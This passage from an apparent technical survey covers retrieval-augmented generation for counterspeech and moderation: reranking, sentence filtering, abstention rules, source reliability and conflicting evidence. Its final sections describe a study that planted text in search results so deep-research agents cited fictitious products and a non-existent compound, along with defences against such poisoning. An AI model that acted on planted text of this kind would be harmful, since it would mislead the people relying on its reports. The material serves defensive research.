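STA is the stance cosine from the first step. SEM, which the papers call semantic overlap, is the cosine between ordinary embeddings of the comment and the hateful post. The weights α and β set the balance between the two. With invented scores and both weights at 0.5, a comment with a semantic score of 0.5 under a post with a stance score of 0.9 gets 0.70, while a comment with 0.8 under a post with 0.4 gets 0.60. The second comment is more similar to the hateful post but is more likely to argue for the wrong side. The system keeps ten comments.

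The last step selects individual sentences. The program places each sentence after the hateful post and the words "However, I disagree." A language model then calculates the perplexity of the combined text, which measures how badly the model predicts it:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The ten sentences with the lowest perplexity go to the next stage, on the theory that a good rebuttal follows naturally from an expression of disagreement.

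This step probably favours bland sentences. "That is simply not true" is easier to predict after "However, I disagree" than a census figure or the name of a report. The method could therefore discard the evidence that retrieval was supposed to find. It also cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one that sounds natural.

*RAUCG* reports a "precision" of 94.75% for the top 30 results, ahead of BM25 and two methods based on embeddings. The paper's formula counts a search as successful if at least one of the 30 results is a correct match, even if the other 29 are useless. Under the usual definition of precision, 94.75% would mean that about 28 of the 30 results were good. The writing stage receives only ten sentences.

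That stage uses a large version of GPT-2 and steers its output to retain the retrieved wording, oppose the post and remain fluent. A classifier judged that 92.0% of the replies countered the post, compared with 87.5% for the best alternative. This share was even higher when *RAUCG* dropped the requirement to retain the retrieved wording, so retrieval does not explain the gain. But the retrieved material did make replies more factual, more informative and less toxic. Three human evaluators would have used 48.2% of the replies, compared with 48.0% for a model trained on expert replies.

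### Training a retriever on the final output

Ranking passages by stance, meaning or fluency relies on a guess about what will help the writing model. Zhou and Chen's method, R3, instead gives the model a passage, checks whether its output is right and trains the retriever on the result.

Before training, their program finds 100 documents for each question and has the language model answer with one document at a time. It records whether each answer was correct and what probability the model gave to the correct answer. A new document later counts as positive if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability with it than with every document that failed, and as negative if that probability is lower than with every document that succeeded. The program ignores anything in between.

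Suppose the correct answer had a probability of up to 0.30 with the failed documents and 0.20 or more with the successful ones. A new document with 0.40 is positive, one with 0.10 is negative, and the program ignores one with 0.25. With these thresholds, the program doesn't have to generate an answer for every new document.

Training then lowers a loss for each question q. The main part of it is

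$$-\log\frac{e^{f(q,d^+)}}{\sum_{d}e^{f(q,d)}}$$

where f is the retriever's score, d<sup>+</sup> is the positive document, and the sum covers all the documents in the training batch. The loss falls when the positive document's score rises above the others. As the retriever changes, it finds new documents, and the program tests those too. Zhou and Chen report an average improvement of 5.2% over the original retriever and 4.9% over the best existing ones, after less than a day of training on four graphics processors.

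The method should suit verdicts fairly well because a platform already has decisions on past posts, so a program can check whether a passage led the model to the correct label. But if some of those decisions were wrong, the retriever will learn to find passages that support the same mistakes.

Counterspeech has no single correct output, so an LLM judge or a person would have to supply the reward. A judge that scores long replies higher would train the retriever to find material for them. An invented statistic could also receive a high reward, which is the same risk as with the model-written debates.

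### When better selection improves the output

Reranking is worth the effort only if the writing model does better with a cleaner set of passages. Li and Ouyang (2025) tested this in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* without building a reranker. They took data in which people had marked the gold knowledge, then varied how much of it the model received and how many distracting sentences were included. This let them simulate selectors of any quality in hundreds of experiments.

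The experiments used 500 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 452 conversational replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The scores in the table measure word overlap with the reference answer or reply, from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | No knowledge | All candidates | Gold knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
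| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 |
| Questions, Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 |
| Conversation, GPT-4o-mini | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.276 |
| Conversation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.216 | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Conversation, Mistral 7B | 0.203 | 0.233 | 0.268 |

The difference between the last two columns is roughly the most that a selector could add. For GPT-4o-mini on questions, it is 0.048, about a seventh of what the model gained from receiving the candidates. Mistral did worse with all the candidates than with none, and perfect selection would more than quadruple its score.

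Conversation is closer to counterspeech. In conversation tasks, perfect selection would increase GPT-4o-mini's gain from the candidates by about half. Part of that increase probably comes from the scoring. Each person had written a reply from one chosen sentence, so giving the model that sentence also reveals which of many acceptable replies to write.

A selector can make results worse by removing useful passages. Suppose two of ten candidates are useful. Passing on all ten gives a precision of 20% (the share of the passages that are useful) and a recall of 100% (the share of the useful passages that get through). Keeping three, of which one is useful, raises precision to 33% but cuts recall to 50%. Li and Ouyang found that recall predicted results better than precision did for the stronger models, so keeping only those three would probably make their output worse. A weak model needs a balance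 of both. When the retriever had already missed much of the gold knowledge, further selection often made results worse.

In another experiment, they removed one gold sentence per question from the HotpotQA labels, which cut the average from 2.4 gold sentences per question to 1.4. When a selector kept exactly the sentences in the damaged labels, the model gave worse answers than with no selection, because the selector had discarded sentences the model needed. Russo's labels, which are based on copied words, are likely to omit useful sentences in the same way.

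These results may not justify skipping reranking and passing on a long list in moderation, even with a strong model. HotpotQA has no candidates that argue for a hateful post, and the harm from letting such a passage through may outweigh the benefit of an extra useful one. However, in the study by Damo and colleagues, the retriever's top three paragraphs improved replies without reranking.

### Choosing a reranker for a moderation system

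Before training anything, a builder can test how much better passage selection could improve the output. Li and Ouyang recommend running the writing model with no knowledge, with all the candidate passages and, if possible, with only the gold passages, which are picked by hand. If the gold passages hardly improve on the full list, the effort should go into the query or the collection instead.

If they do improve on it, a capable general language model with a question written for the task is a sensible first reranker. Russo's results suggest that a small reranker as released may do little better than chance on hateful posts. The test should use realistic lists, such as 20 candidates for each of 100 posts. At 15 seconds per passage, one person needs just over eight hours to mark all 2,000 as useful, useless or hostile. Each mark should depend on whether the passage could support a good reply,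 regardless of what an existing reply used.

The builder should then count the useful and the hostile passages among those the writing model would receive. Average precision treats useless and hostile passages alike, although hostile ones can do much more damage. If hostile passages still get through the reranker, they make good negative examples for fine-tuning, especially when each is paired with a passage on the same topic that opposes the post. A reranker trained only on unrelated negatives can score well just by recognising the topic.

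## Discarding weak passages and deciding when to use none

A reranker always puts some passage first, so the system also needs a way to reject passages, sometimes all of them.

### Score thresholds

The simplest filter keeps only the passages that score above a threshold, up to a maximum of k. Of the three invented passages for "Muslims are invading our country", a cosine threshold of 0.7 drops the sentence about the Normans (0.36) and keeps the one about the census (0.80), but it also keeps the hostile passage (0.96). Raising the threshold to 0.9 is worse because it leaves only the hostile passage.

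A stricter threshold helps only if the score measures usefulness. A reranker's estimate of whether the passage could support a reply is a better basis for the threshold than similarity. The builder has to set the threshold on labelled examples, because a score of 0.7 may mean quite different things from different models.

### Keeping single sentences

A good passage often contains sentences that do not help. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced FilCo, which filters sentence by sentence. During training, a program has the right answer and can score each sentence in one of three ways. It can check whether the sentence contains the answer, count the words the two share, or calculate how much the sentence raises the model's probability of giving that answer:

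$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, sentence})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the sentence helps. The program keeps the best sentence. A second model then learns to pick that sentence using only the question and the passage, because a live system does not have the answer.

With two small models, FilCo outperformed using full passages on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 8.6 points, and shortened prompts by 44% to 64%. For fact verification, where the answer is only "supports" or "refutes", the word-overlap measure compares each sentence with the claim instead of the answer. Wang and colleagues warn that this can select text that reinforces a false claim. Their paper is inconsistent about which measure produced its fact-verification results, so the 4 to 6 point gain on that task does not show that word overlap is safe.

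In moderation, a filter that keeps only one sentence of a fact-check can keep the false claim and drop its correction, so it should keep or discard the two together.

*E2E-AFG* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaces FilCo's two models with one that learns both to write the answer and to recognise which passages contain it. It scored 0.13 to 1.83 points higher than FilCo. But the model still receives every passage and only learns to give some of them less attention. A moderation team that wants to be sure a hostile passage had no influence on a reply needs a filter that removes the passage before the model receives it.

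### Grading the results and searching again

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used the filter's judgement to decide whether to search elsewhere. Their system, Corrective RAG, works as follows:

1. A small evaluator model reads the question with each retrieved document, usually ten in all, and gives each a relevance score from −1 to 1.
2. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the results. It cuts them into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip and discards the irrelevant ones.
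3. If every document scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all. ChatGPT turns the question into keywords for a web search, and the system filters the pages it finds in the same way.
4. In all other cases, the system uses both the filtered documents and the filtered web pages.

On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, this raised Llama 2's accuracy from 50.5% to 54.9%. Filtering the strips seems to have mattered more than choosing among the three actions. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points when Yan and colleagues removed the filtering, but by at most 1.7 points when they removed any one action.

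Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with a different writing model and scored 54.4%, against 51.4% for ordinary retrieval. The comparison is not quite fair, because ordinary retrieval used only the top document. The results for each evaluator verdict are more informative. The model answered 78.1% of questions correctly when the evaluator approved the retrieved results, 36.1% when it rejected them all and the model answered without them, and only 19.3% when it was uncertain. Adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy in the uncertain cases to 23.0%, but the reported overall score fell to 53.2%, which the paper does not explain.

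In nine examples Yalavarthi examined, the evaluator's scores depended mainly on whether the question and document named the same person or thing. It gave a low score to a correct document about who directed *Titanic*, probably because its training data contained few film titles. On school science questions, which rarely name anyone, it was uncertain 88.3% of the time. Hateful posts often name a group but no individual, so an evaluator like this would probably be uncertain about many of them. If it matched on the group's name, it would accept hostile passages along with useful ones.

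### Models that judge their own passages

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same model to write text and judge retrieved passages. GPT-4 labelled training examples with special markers, and a Llama 2 model learned to produce them. One marker indicates whether to search. If the model searches, it drafts a continuation from each passage separately, then marks whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the draft and how useful the draft is. The system keeps the draft with the best marks.

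Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on PopQA and on the health claims in PubHealth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ordinary Llama 2 and with the version trained for Self-RAG.

| Method | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, trained | PubHealth, ordinary | PubHealth, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without filtering | 50.5 | 52.8 | 48.9 | 39.0 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 |
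| Self-RAG | 29.0 | 54.9 | 0.7 | 72.4 |
| Both combined | 49.0 | 61.8 | 0.6 | 74.8 |

Self-RAG performed much worse without its special training, so a builder would have to repeat that training for each new model. This is a serious drawback when models improve every few months, and it rules out commercial models that the builder cannot retrain. Corrective RAG can work with any writing model, but its evaluator needs training. Today a builder would more likely give a general language model written instructions for grading passages.

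### Whether the passages are sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful standard for such instructions. It defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

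This standard applies to the whole set of passages, so two that are useless alone can be sufficient together. It does not require knowing the right answer, so a program can apply it to new questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. In a different test earlier that year, Yan and colleagues found ChatGPT 58% to 65% accurate at grading search results, compared with 84% for their trained evaluator.

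Joren and colleagues used these labels to study when models answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Ideally, a model would abstain whenever it could not answer correctly. Adding retrieved text made models answer more questions correctly but abstain less often. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. When the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer. They also made mistakes with sufficient text, so better retrieval alone would not have removed all the errors.

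But the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. Sometimes the models could answer without the text or guessed between two options. In other cases, the text provided one missing piece of information and the model supplied the rest. A rule that discards every insufficient set of passages would lose these answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. A simple statistical model predicted errors from both, and the system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. The share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by between 2% and 10%. The sufficiency label did not improve the results on one dataset where Google's smaller Gemma model scored only 18.4%. Training models to answer "I don't know" was less reliable, because they still gave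 wrong answers more often than they abstained.

For counterspeech, the grading model could check whether the passages alone are enough to write a specific reply to the post's claim. This would not test whether the passages are true, so a web page that repeated GPT-2's false figure for the UK's Muslim population would still count as sufficient.

### How much a passage changes the answer

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) scores a passage d for a question x by how much it raises the model's confidence in the right answer y:

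$$DIG(d\mid x)=p(y\mid x,d)-p(y\mid x)$$

If the probability of the right answer is 0.20 without the passage and 0.75 with it, the score is 0.55. If the passage lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, the score is −0.40. Scores near zero are ambiguous because the passage may be useless or repeat information the model already has.

The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single unlikely token can make it tiny. The method therefore averages each token's probability with its neighbours' and gives extra weight to the first three tokens.

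Calculating the score requires knowing the right answer, which a live system doesn't have. The researchers therefore scored passages for 110,000 trivia questions and trained a small reranker to predict the scores. They treated scores above 0.5 as good and scores below −0.2 as harmful. A passage cannot lower a probability below zero, so if the probability starts at 0.15, the score cannot fall below −0.2. Finding harmful passages therefore requires questions that the model can already answer.

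The reranker is trained to separate good passages from harmful ones and to rank the good ones higher. In use, it reorders 100 retrieved passages, drops those it scores below 0.2 and passes on at most four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-72B, including with two standard rerankers, BGE and GTE. FM2 is a set of claims to verify.

| Dataset | No reranker | BGE | GTE | *InfoGain-RAG* |
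|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 | 58.1 |
| PopQA | 34.0 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| FM2 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 80.4 | 83.4 |

GTE is about 20 times larger than the new reranker. With an older Llama 2 model, *InfoGain-RAG* also scored higher on TriviaQA (76.2%) than Self-RAG (69.3%) and Corrective RAG (74.5%).

Most of the improvement came from reordering. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B reached 73.6% with reordering alone, and filtering added 2.7 points. Across six models, filtering added 1.1 to 3.6 points. The system keeps at least two passages even when none reaches the threshold. A moderation system should drop that rule so that it can reject every passage.

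*Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) filters passages without needing known correct answers. Its method measures how uncertain the model is about each next token as it writes, first without a passage and then with it, and discards passages that do not reduce the average uncertainty by a set amount. In a representative test with several passages, this improved answers by a relative 12% to 20% and cut the input by more than three quarters. Most of the benefit in this test came from discarding passages. The other rerankers had little chance to help because they barely changed which five passages the model received.

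The method needs no training, but it has to run the model once with each candidate passage and once with none, and it needs access to token probabilities. It also favors passages that make the model more confident, whether or not the model is right. Suppose a model's uncertainty about the UK's Muslim population is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The census sentence might lower it to 0.25, and the page with the false figure, which states the number more directly, might lower it to 0.20. The false page would score higher. *InfoGain-RAG* is somewhat less prone to this problem because its training uses correct answers, but according to its limitations section, the score cannot identify factual errors in a passage.

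### Predicting whether retrieval will help

A system can also keep or discard the whole set of passages at once. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) defines the benefit as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieval to answer quality without it. On one dataset, the benefit was negative for more than 30% of questions, meaning that retrieval made the answer worse.

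Signals from the question alone, such as how rare its words are, barely predicted this benefit, with correlations mostly between 0 and 0.1. A trained model that read the question and the passages usually reached 0.3 to 0.5. The best predictor reached 0.45 to 0.89, but it had to read both finished answers.

The Internal Prober is a compromise that works after the search but before the model writes anything. The model processes the question once alone and once with the top five passages. Each time, small trained components use its internal state to estimate how good the answer would be. The system uses the passages only if the predicted benefit is above zero. Correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61.

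The table shows GPT-4o's average quality ratings for answers produced using keyword search and Falcon-3-10B, a small open model. The last column shows the result of always making the better choice.

| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Internal Prober | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.587 |
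| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |

The prober captured about 30% of the possible improvement on two datasets and 8% on HotpotQA, where the difference from always retrieving was not statistically significant. On the study's other quality measures, the benefit was usually smaller with a stronger retriever and sometimes disappeared. The method also needs thousands of training questions and access to the model's internals. Dado and colleagues tested it only on models with 8 to 10 billion parameters.

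For moderation, the most useful result may be that the question-only signals failed. A system can still detect that a post makes no factual claim and skip the search, as Nath and colleagues' system does. If the post makes one, the system should examine the passages before deciding whether they will help.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCast*, make the prediction for a whole retriever, before anyone deploys it. In the simpler version, they run the writing model on a small set of questions with no passages, with only supportive passages and with only misleading ones. This gives the average gain from good passages, G<sub>+</sub>, and the average change from bad ones, G<sub>−</sub>, which may be negative. If a share ρ of a retriever's passages is supportive, the forecast is

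$$\Delta=\rho\,G_{+}+(1-\rho)\,G_{-}$$

With 32 questions and 96 model runs, the method correctly identified which of 14 retrieval set-ups were worth using. Its average error was 2.75 points. Testing every set-up directly on the same questions took 480 runs and gave an average error of 9.59 points. The method's formula assumes that a half-good set of passages gives half the effect, which fails when an answer needs two passages together. A second version handles that case.

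### A decision rule for one passage

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single passage. Let p be the chance that the passage is good, g the gain if it is, and l the loss if it is bad, both compared with writing without it. The expected benefit is pg − (1 − p)l. This is positive when

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a sound statistic improves a counterspeech reply by 10 units, and a false or hostile passage worsens it by 30 because the NGO has to withdraw the reply and the poster gains a talking point. A passage is then worth using only if its probability of being sound is above 30 / 40 = 0.75. At 0.6, the expected result is 6 − 12 = −6, and at 0.8 it is 8 − 6 = +2.

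The threshold depends on what happens to the draft. The losses below are also illustrative.

| What happens to the draft | Gain | Loss | Chance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert checks every claim against its source | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| An expert skims it | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| The system publishes it automatically | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |

This rule requires the probability that a passage is good, which a reranker's score may not equal. The builder can estimate that probability by labeling a few hundred passages and grouping them by score. If only 35 of 50 passages with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 are good, a passage in that group has about a 0.70 chance of being good, and the system should reject it when the threshold is 0.75.

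Some bad passages also do more harm than others. An irrelevant one might do 2 units of harm and a hostile one 30. A passage with a 70% chance of being good, 25% of being irrelevant and 5% of being hostile has an expected value of 7 − 0.5 − 1.5 = +5, but the simple rule would have rejected it. Where possible, the grading model should therefore estimate the chances of hostility and irrelevance separately.

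The threshold for including a passage should rise as the reply gains more evidence, because a second statistic usually adds less than the first. If the second would add 5 units of benefit when it helps and do 30 units of harm when it doesn't, its chance of helping must be above 30 / 35, or about 0.86, to justify including it.

### What strict filtering loses

Raising the threshold removes good passages as well as bad ones, which matters most for posts that have few good passages. If a filter wrongly rejects 30% of good passages, independently of one another, a post with five good passages loses them all only 0.2% of the time, but a post with one loses it 30% of the time. Posts about small or rarely studied groups are more likely to have only one.

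Filters may also discard passages about rare facts. The evaluator in Corrective RAG gave low scores to names of a kind it had seldom seen in training, and a moderation filter could do the same with the names of small ethnic groups or local organisations. Scoring by confidence gain should in principle work better for rare facts, because a passage adds most when the model doesn't already know the answer. But the reranker only predicts that gain, and its predictions may be poor for topics missing from its training data.

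Filtering can also remove minority viewpoints. A community group's account may conflict with an official report, and under Joren and colleagues' definition, an unresolved contradiction makes the whole set of passages insufficient. A builder who wants more sets to pass might remove the dissenting source, which could be the only one from the people the post attacks. The question-answering studies above did not measure this loss, and their scoring against reference answers probably would not reveal it.

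They also did not measure whether strict filtering makes replies more generic, but it probably does. A model without evidence tends to write general appeals to tolerance, and volunteers in Damo and colleagues' study found replies without retrieval less effective.

A builder can check for these losses by reading a sample of rejected passages for each targeted group and counting how many posts about each group are left with no passages. If good passages keep failing, having experts review every source may be better than lowering the threshold. Expert review reduces the loss l, so the system can safely accept more uncertain passages.

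### When nothing passes

The program should decide what to do when nothing passes, because a language model that receives weak passages often answers anyway. A reasonable sequence for counterspeech is:

1. Search once more with a different query or an approved second collection, and apply the same filter to the results. One retry is usually enough, since each further search is another chance for a bad passage to pass by luck.
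2. If the second search also fails, send the writing model no passages at all. Including the best of the rejected ones would undo the filter.
3. Decide whether the post needs evidence. A reply to an insult can defend the people it targets without citing anything. For such posts, tell the model that it has no sources and must not include statistics, named studies or recent events, and reject any draft that contains them.
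4. If the post makes a factual claim that the reply would have to refute, hand it to a person. Show the queries and the rejected passages, with the reason for each rejection, so that the person can rescue a good passage or see what to look for.
5. If nobody is available, publish nothing. Failing to find evidence against a claim does not show that the claim is true or false, and the reply should not imply either.
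6. Record the post and the missing fact. Several similar failures point to a gap in the collection, or to a filter that is too strict for that group.

Explanations and verdicts need different fallbacks when the search finds nothing useful. For an explanation, the system can give the post's literal meaning and tell the moderator that it found nothing to support a hidden one. For a verdict, the prompt should include the platform's main rules whatever the search returns. If the decision depends on a more specific rule or a past case that the system could not find, a human moderator should make it.

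## Handling sources that are false, conflicting or planted

A passage can pass every relevance check and still be false. A web page that repeated GPT-2's figure of 16,938,000 Muslims in the UK would be one example.

Bad information gets into search results in several ways. An honest source may contain a mistake or an outdated figure. Two sources may disagree, sometimes because they count different things. Someone may also have planted text for a system to retrieve. No single check covers all of these. A date check catches an old figure but not a planted one. A majority vote among sources can reject an isolated lie but may also discard one of two correct figures.

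### Outdated facts and false ones

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared true statements about the wrong year, place or person with false ones. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. For that question, the true passage gives the 2016 rate and labels it as such, while the false passage presents the 2016 rate as the 2015 one, so both point to the same wrong answer.

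The study tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a passage. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong answer.

| Passages in the prompt | True but inapplicable (%) | False (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage only | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| Right passage first, then misleading | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Misleading passage first, then right | 1.4 | 38.1 |

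One model, OLMo-2-13B, inflates the 29.3%; the other five averaged 20.6%. For all six, a correctly dated passage almost removed the effect of an inapplicable one. It gave much less protection against a false passage that came first, which is a concern because many systems list passages in rank order. The prompt put the passages after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and the experiment cannot show whether being first or being closest mattered.

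The models were poor at noticing the mismatch. When asked separately whether the inapplicable passage applied to the question, they judged correctly 62.4% of the time, but still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions they had judged correctly. A program that compares the year, place and group in each passage with those in the query is therefore a useful safeguard.

Wang, Chu and colleagues also told the models to answer only from applicable passages and to abstain otherwise. When the models had only an inapplicable passage, wrong answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models mostly abstained. A moderation team may accept that trade-off. The instruction did little to prevent errors from false passages, since it also barred the models from using their own knowledge to correct a passage. Given only a false passage, they still chose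 the wrong answer 69.4% of the time.

### Misleading text from ordinary discussions

Those passages were written for the experiment. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a fact-checking benchmark that instead uses misleading text people had posted on Reddit for their own reasons. It contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 related Reddit documents. Each claim has a true or false verdict based on ratings by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

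GPT-4 judged each claim using one document at a time, and its answer determined the document's label. A document counted as supporting if GPT-4 reached the PolitiFact verdict (2,685 documents), as misleading if it reached the opposite one (1,812), and as unrelated if it found the document had no bearing on the claim (11,834). The misleading documents tend to leave something out, describe a different period or state an opinion that a model treats as fact, and they rarely contain an outright falsehood.

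The table gives the percentage of claims that five of the eight tested models judged correctly.

| Model | No documents | Top result | Top five results | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

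Retrieval lowered the accuracy of all eight models, although the prompts included a warning that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. The loss was less than a point for o4-mini. The top result was misleading for 21.3% of claims, and the top five included at least one misleading document for 44.8%.

The last column exaggerates the danger of an ordinary search, because its documents were selected for having fooled GPT-4. The collection also contained only Reddit posts, with no official statistics or fact-checks to weigh against them. RAGuard is therefore better evidence about the effects of a bad collection than about retrieval in general.

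Llama 2 scored 50.6% without documents but only 37.2% with Corrective RAG, which grades retrieved text for relevance and searches the web when the grade is too low. It ran a web search for 70.1% of the claims, but general sources such as Wikipedia offered little help with detailed political claims.

### Which passages models follow

An early study of conflicting evidence suggested that signs of quality had little effect on which source a model followed. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone left the win rate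 unchanged or lowered it. Edits that only made a paragraph look more relevant to the question raised the win rate.

These were models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompts did not include the web address or date, so the models often had little sign of who had published a paragraph. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of naming the source. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one fact, and attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

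Repeating the social media user's table in the prompt was enough to overturn that preference. All 13 models then favoured it over the government's table, even though both copies came from the same user. When the prompt instead showed the table once and named two users who agreed on it, the models still favoured the government's. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

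Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. Removing duplicates before the model receives them is simpler, but it is harder in a real collection than in this experiment because copies on the web are often reworded.

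### Text planted for a system to find

People who campaign against a minority have an obvious reason to influence the evidence that a moderation system retrieves. No study here tests that directly, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) covers a commercial version of the problem. The researchers asked three open-source deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations, 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cryptocurrency.

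Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The same few pages came up repeatedly for differently worded questions, so one added comment could affect many reports. To test this without posting anything online, Zhang and colleagues altered search results inside a simulation, adding text that recommended a fictitious product or business.

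With one page altered per topic, the altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the fictitious name. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports mentioned a compound that does not exist. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without posting false text on the live web. Public-posting sites supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, so exposure probably varies widely between agents.

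They examined defences at three points:

- **Blocking the sites.** Excluding eight public-posting sites closes this route. Average report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures the loss of first-hand experience. Counterspeech seldom needs a Reddit comment as evidence, so an NGO would give up little.
- **Screening the retrieved text.** A standard filter rejects text with high perplexity. The planted text was more predictable than ordinary posts, so this filter would tend to remove the wrong ones. Having a language model inspect every user-written snippet would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. The paper estimates that cost but does not measure how much planted text the inspection would catch.
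- **Checking the finished report.** An altered report looked more like the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic looked like one another. The planted text changed so little that a test for unusual reports would miss it.

### Allow-lists and credibility weights

An allow-list restricts the search to approved publishers, which keeps most planted pages from reaching the model. It does not catch an approved publisher's mistakes or the false claims that institutional documents quote. Approving whole websites is too broad, because a newspaper's site may include readers' comments and sponsored articles. A narrower entry, such as the data pages of a national statistics office, is safer.

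A softer method keeps every source but lowers the rank of doubtful ones. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's similarity by a reliability value for its source. If the hostile passage about invasion has a similarity of 0.96 and comes from a site with a reliability of 0.3, it scores 0.29. The census passage, with a similarity of 0.80 and a source reliability of 0.95, scores 0.76 and ranks higher.

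Multiplying similarity by reliability can rank an authoritative source above a more relevant one. A vague ministry press release with a similarity of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.95 scores 0.71, while a community group's precise answer, with 0.90 and 0.75, scores 0.68. A system can avoid this by first setting a minimum reliability, then ranking the remaining passages by usefulness alone.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) notes that estimating a source's reliability typically means having people check facts, which takes a lot of work. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If 47 of 50 checked claims from a source are correct, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.98. Reliability can also vary widely by subject, so a single value for everything a source publishes may mislead.

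### Answering from each passage separately

When all the passages share one prompt, a single false one can affect how the model uses the rest. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by keeping the passages apart:

1. The program splits the retrieved passages into groups, normally one passage per group.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know".
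3. The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is 3 or 20% of the answers that were not "I don't know", whichever is lower.
5. The model writes the final answer from the question and those keywords, without the passages.

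One bad passage can therefore raise any keyword's count by only one. For multiple-choice questions, a simple vote replaces the last three steps, and the protection is easy to prove. If the leading answer's margin among the honest passages is larger than the number of planted passages, the planted passages can't change the result, whatever they contain.

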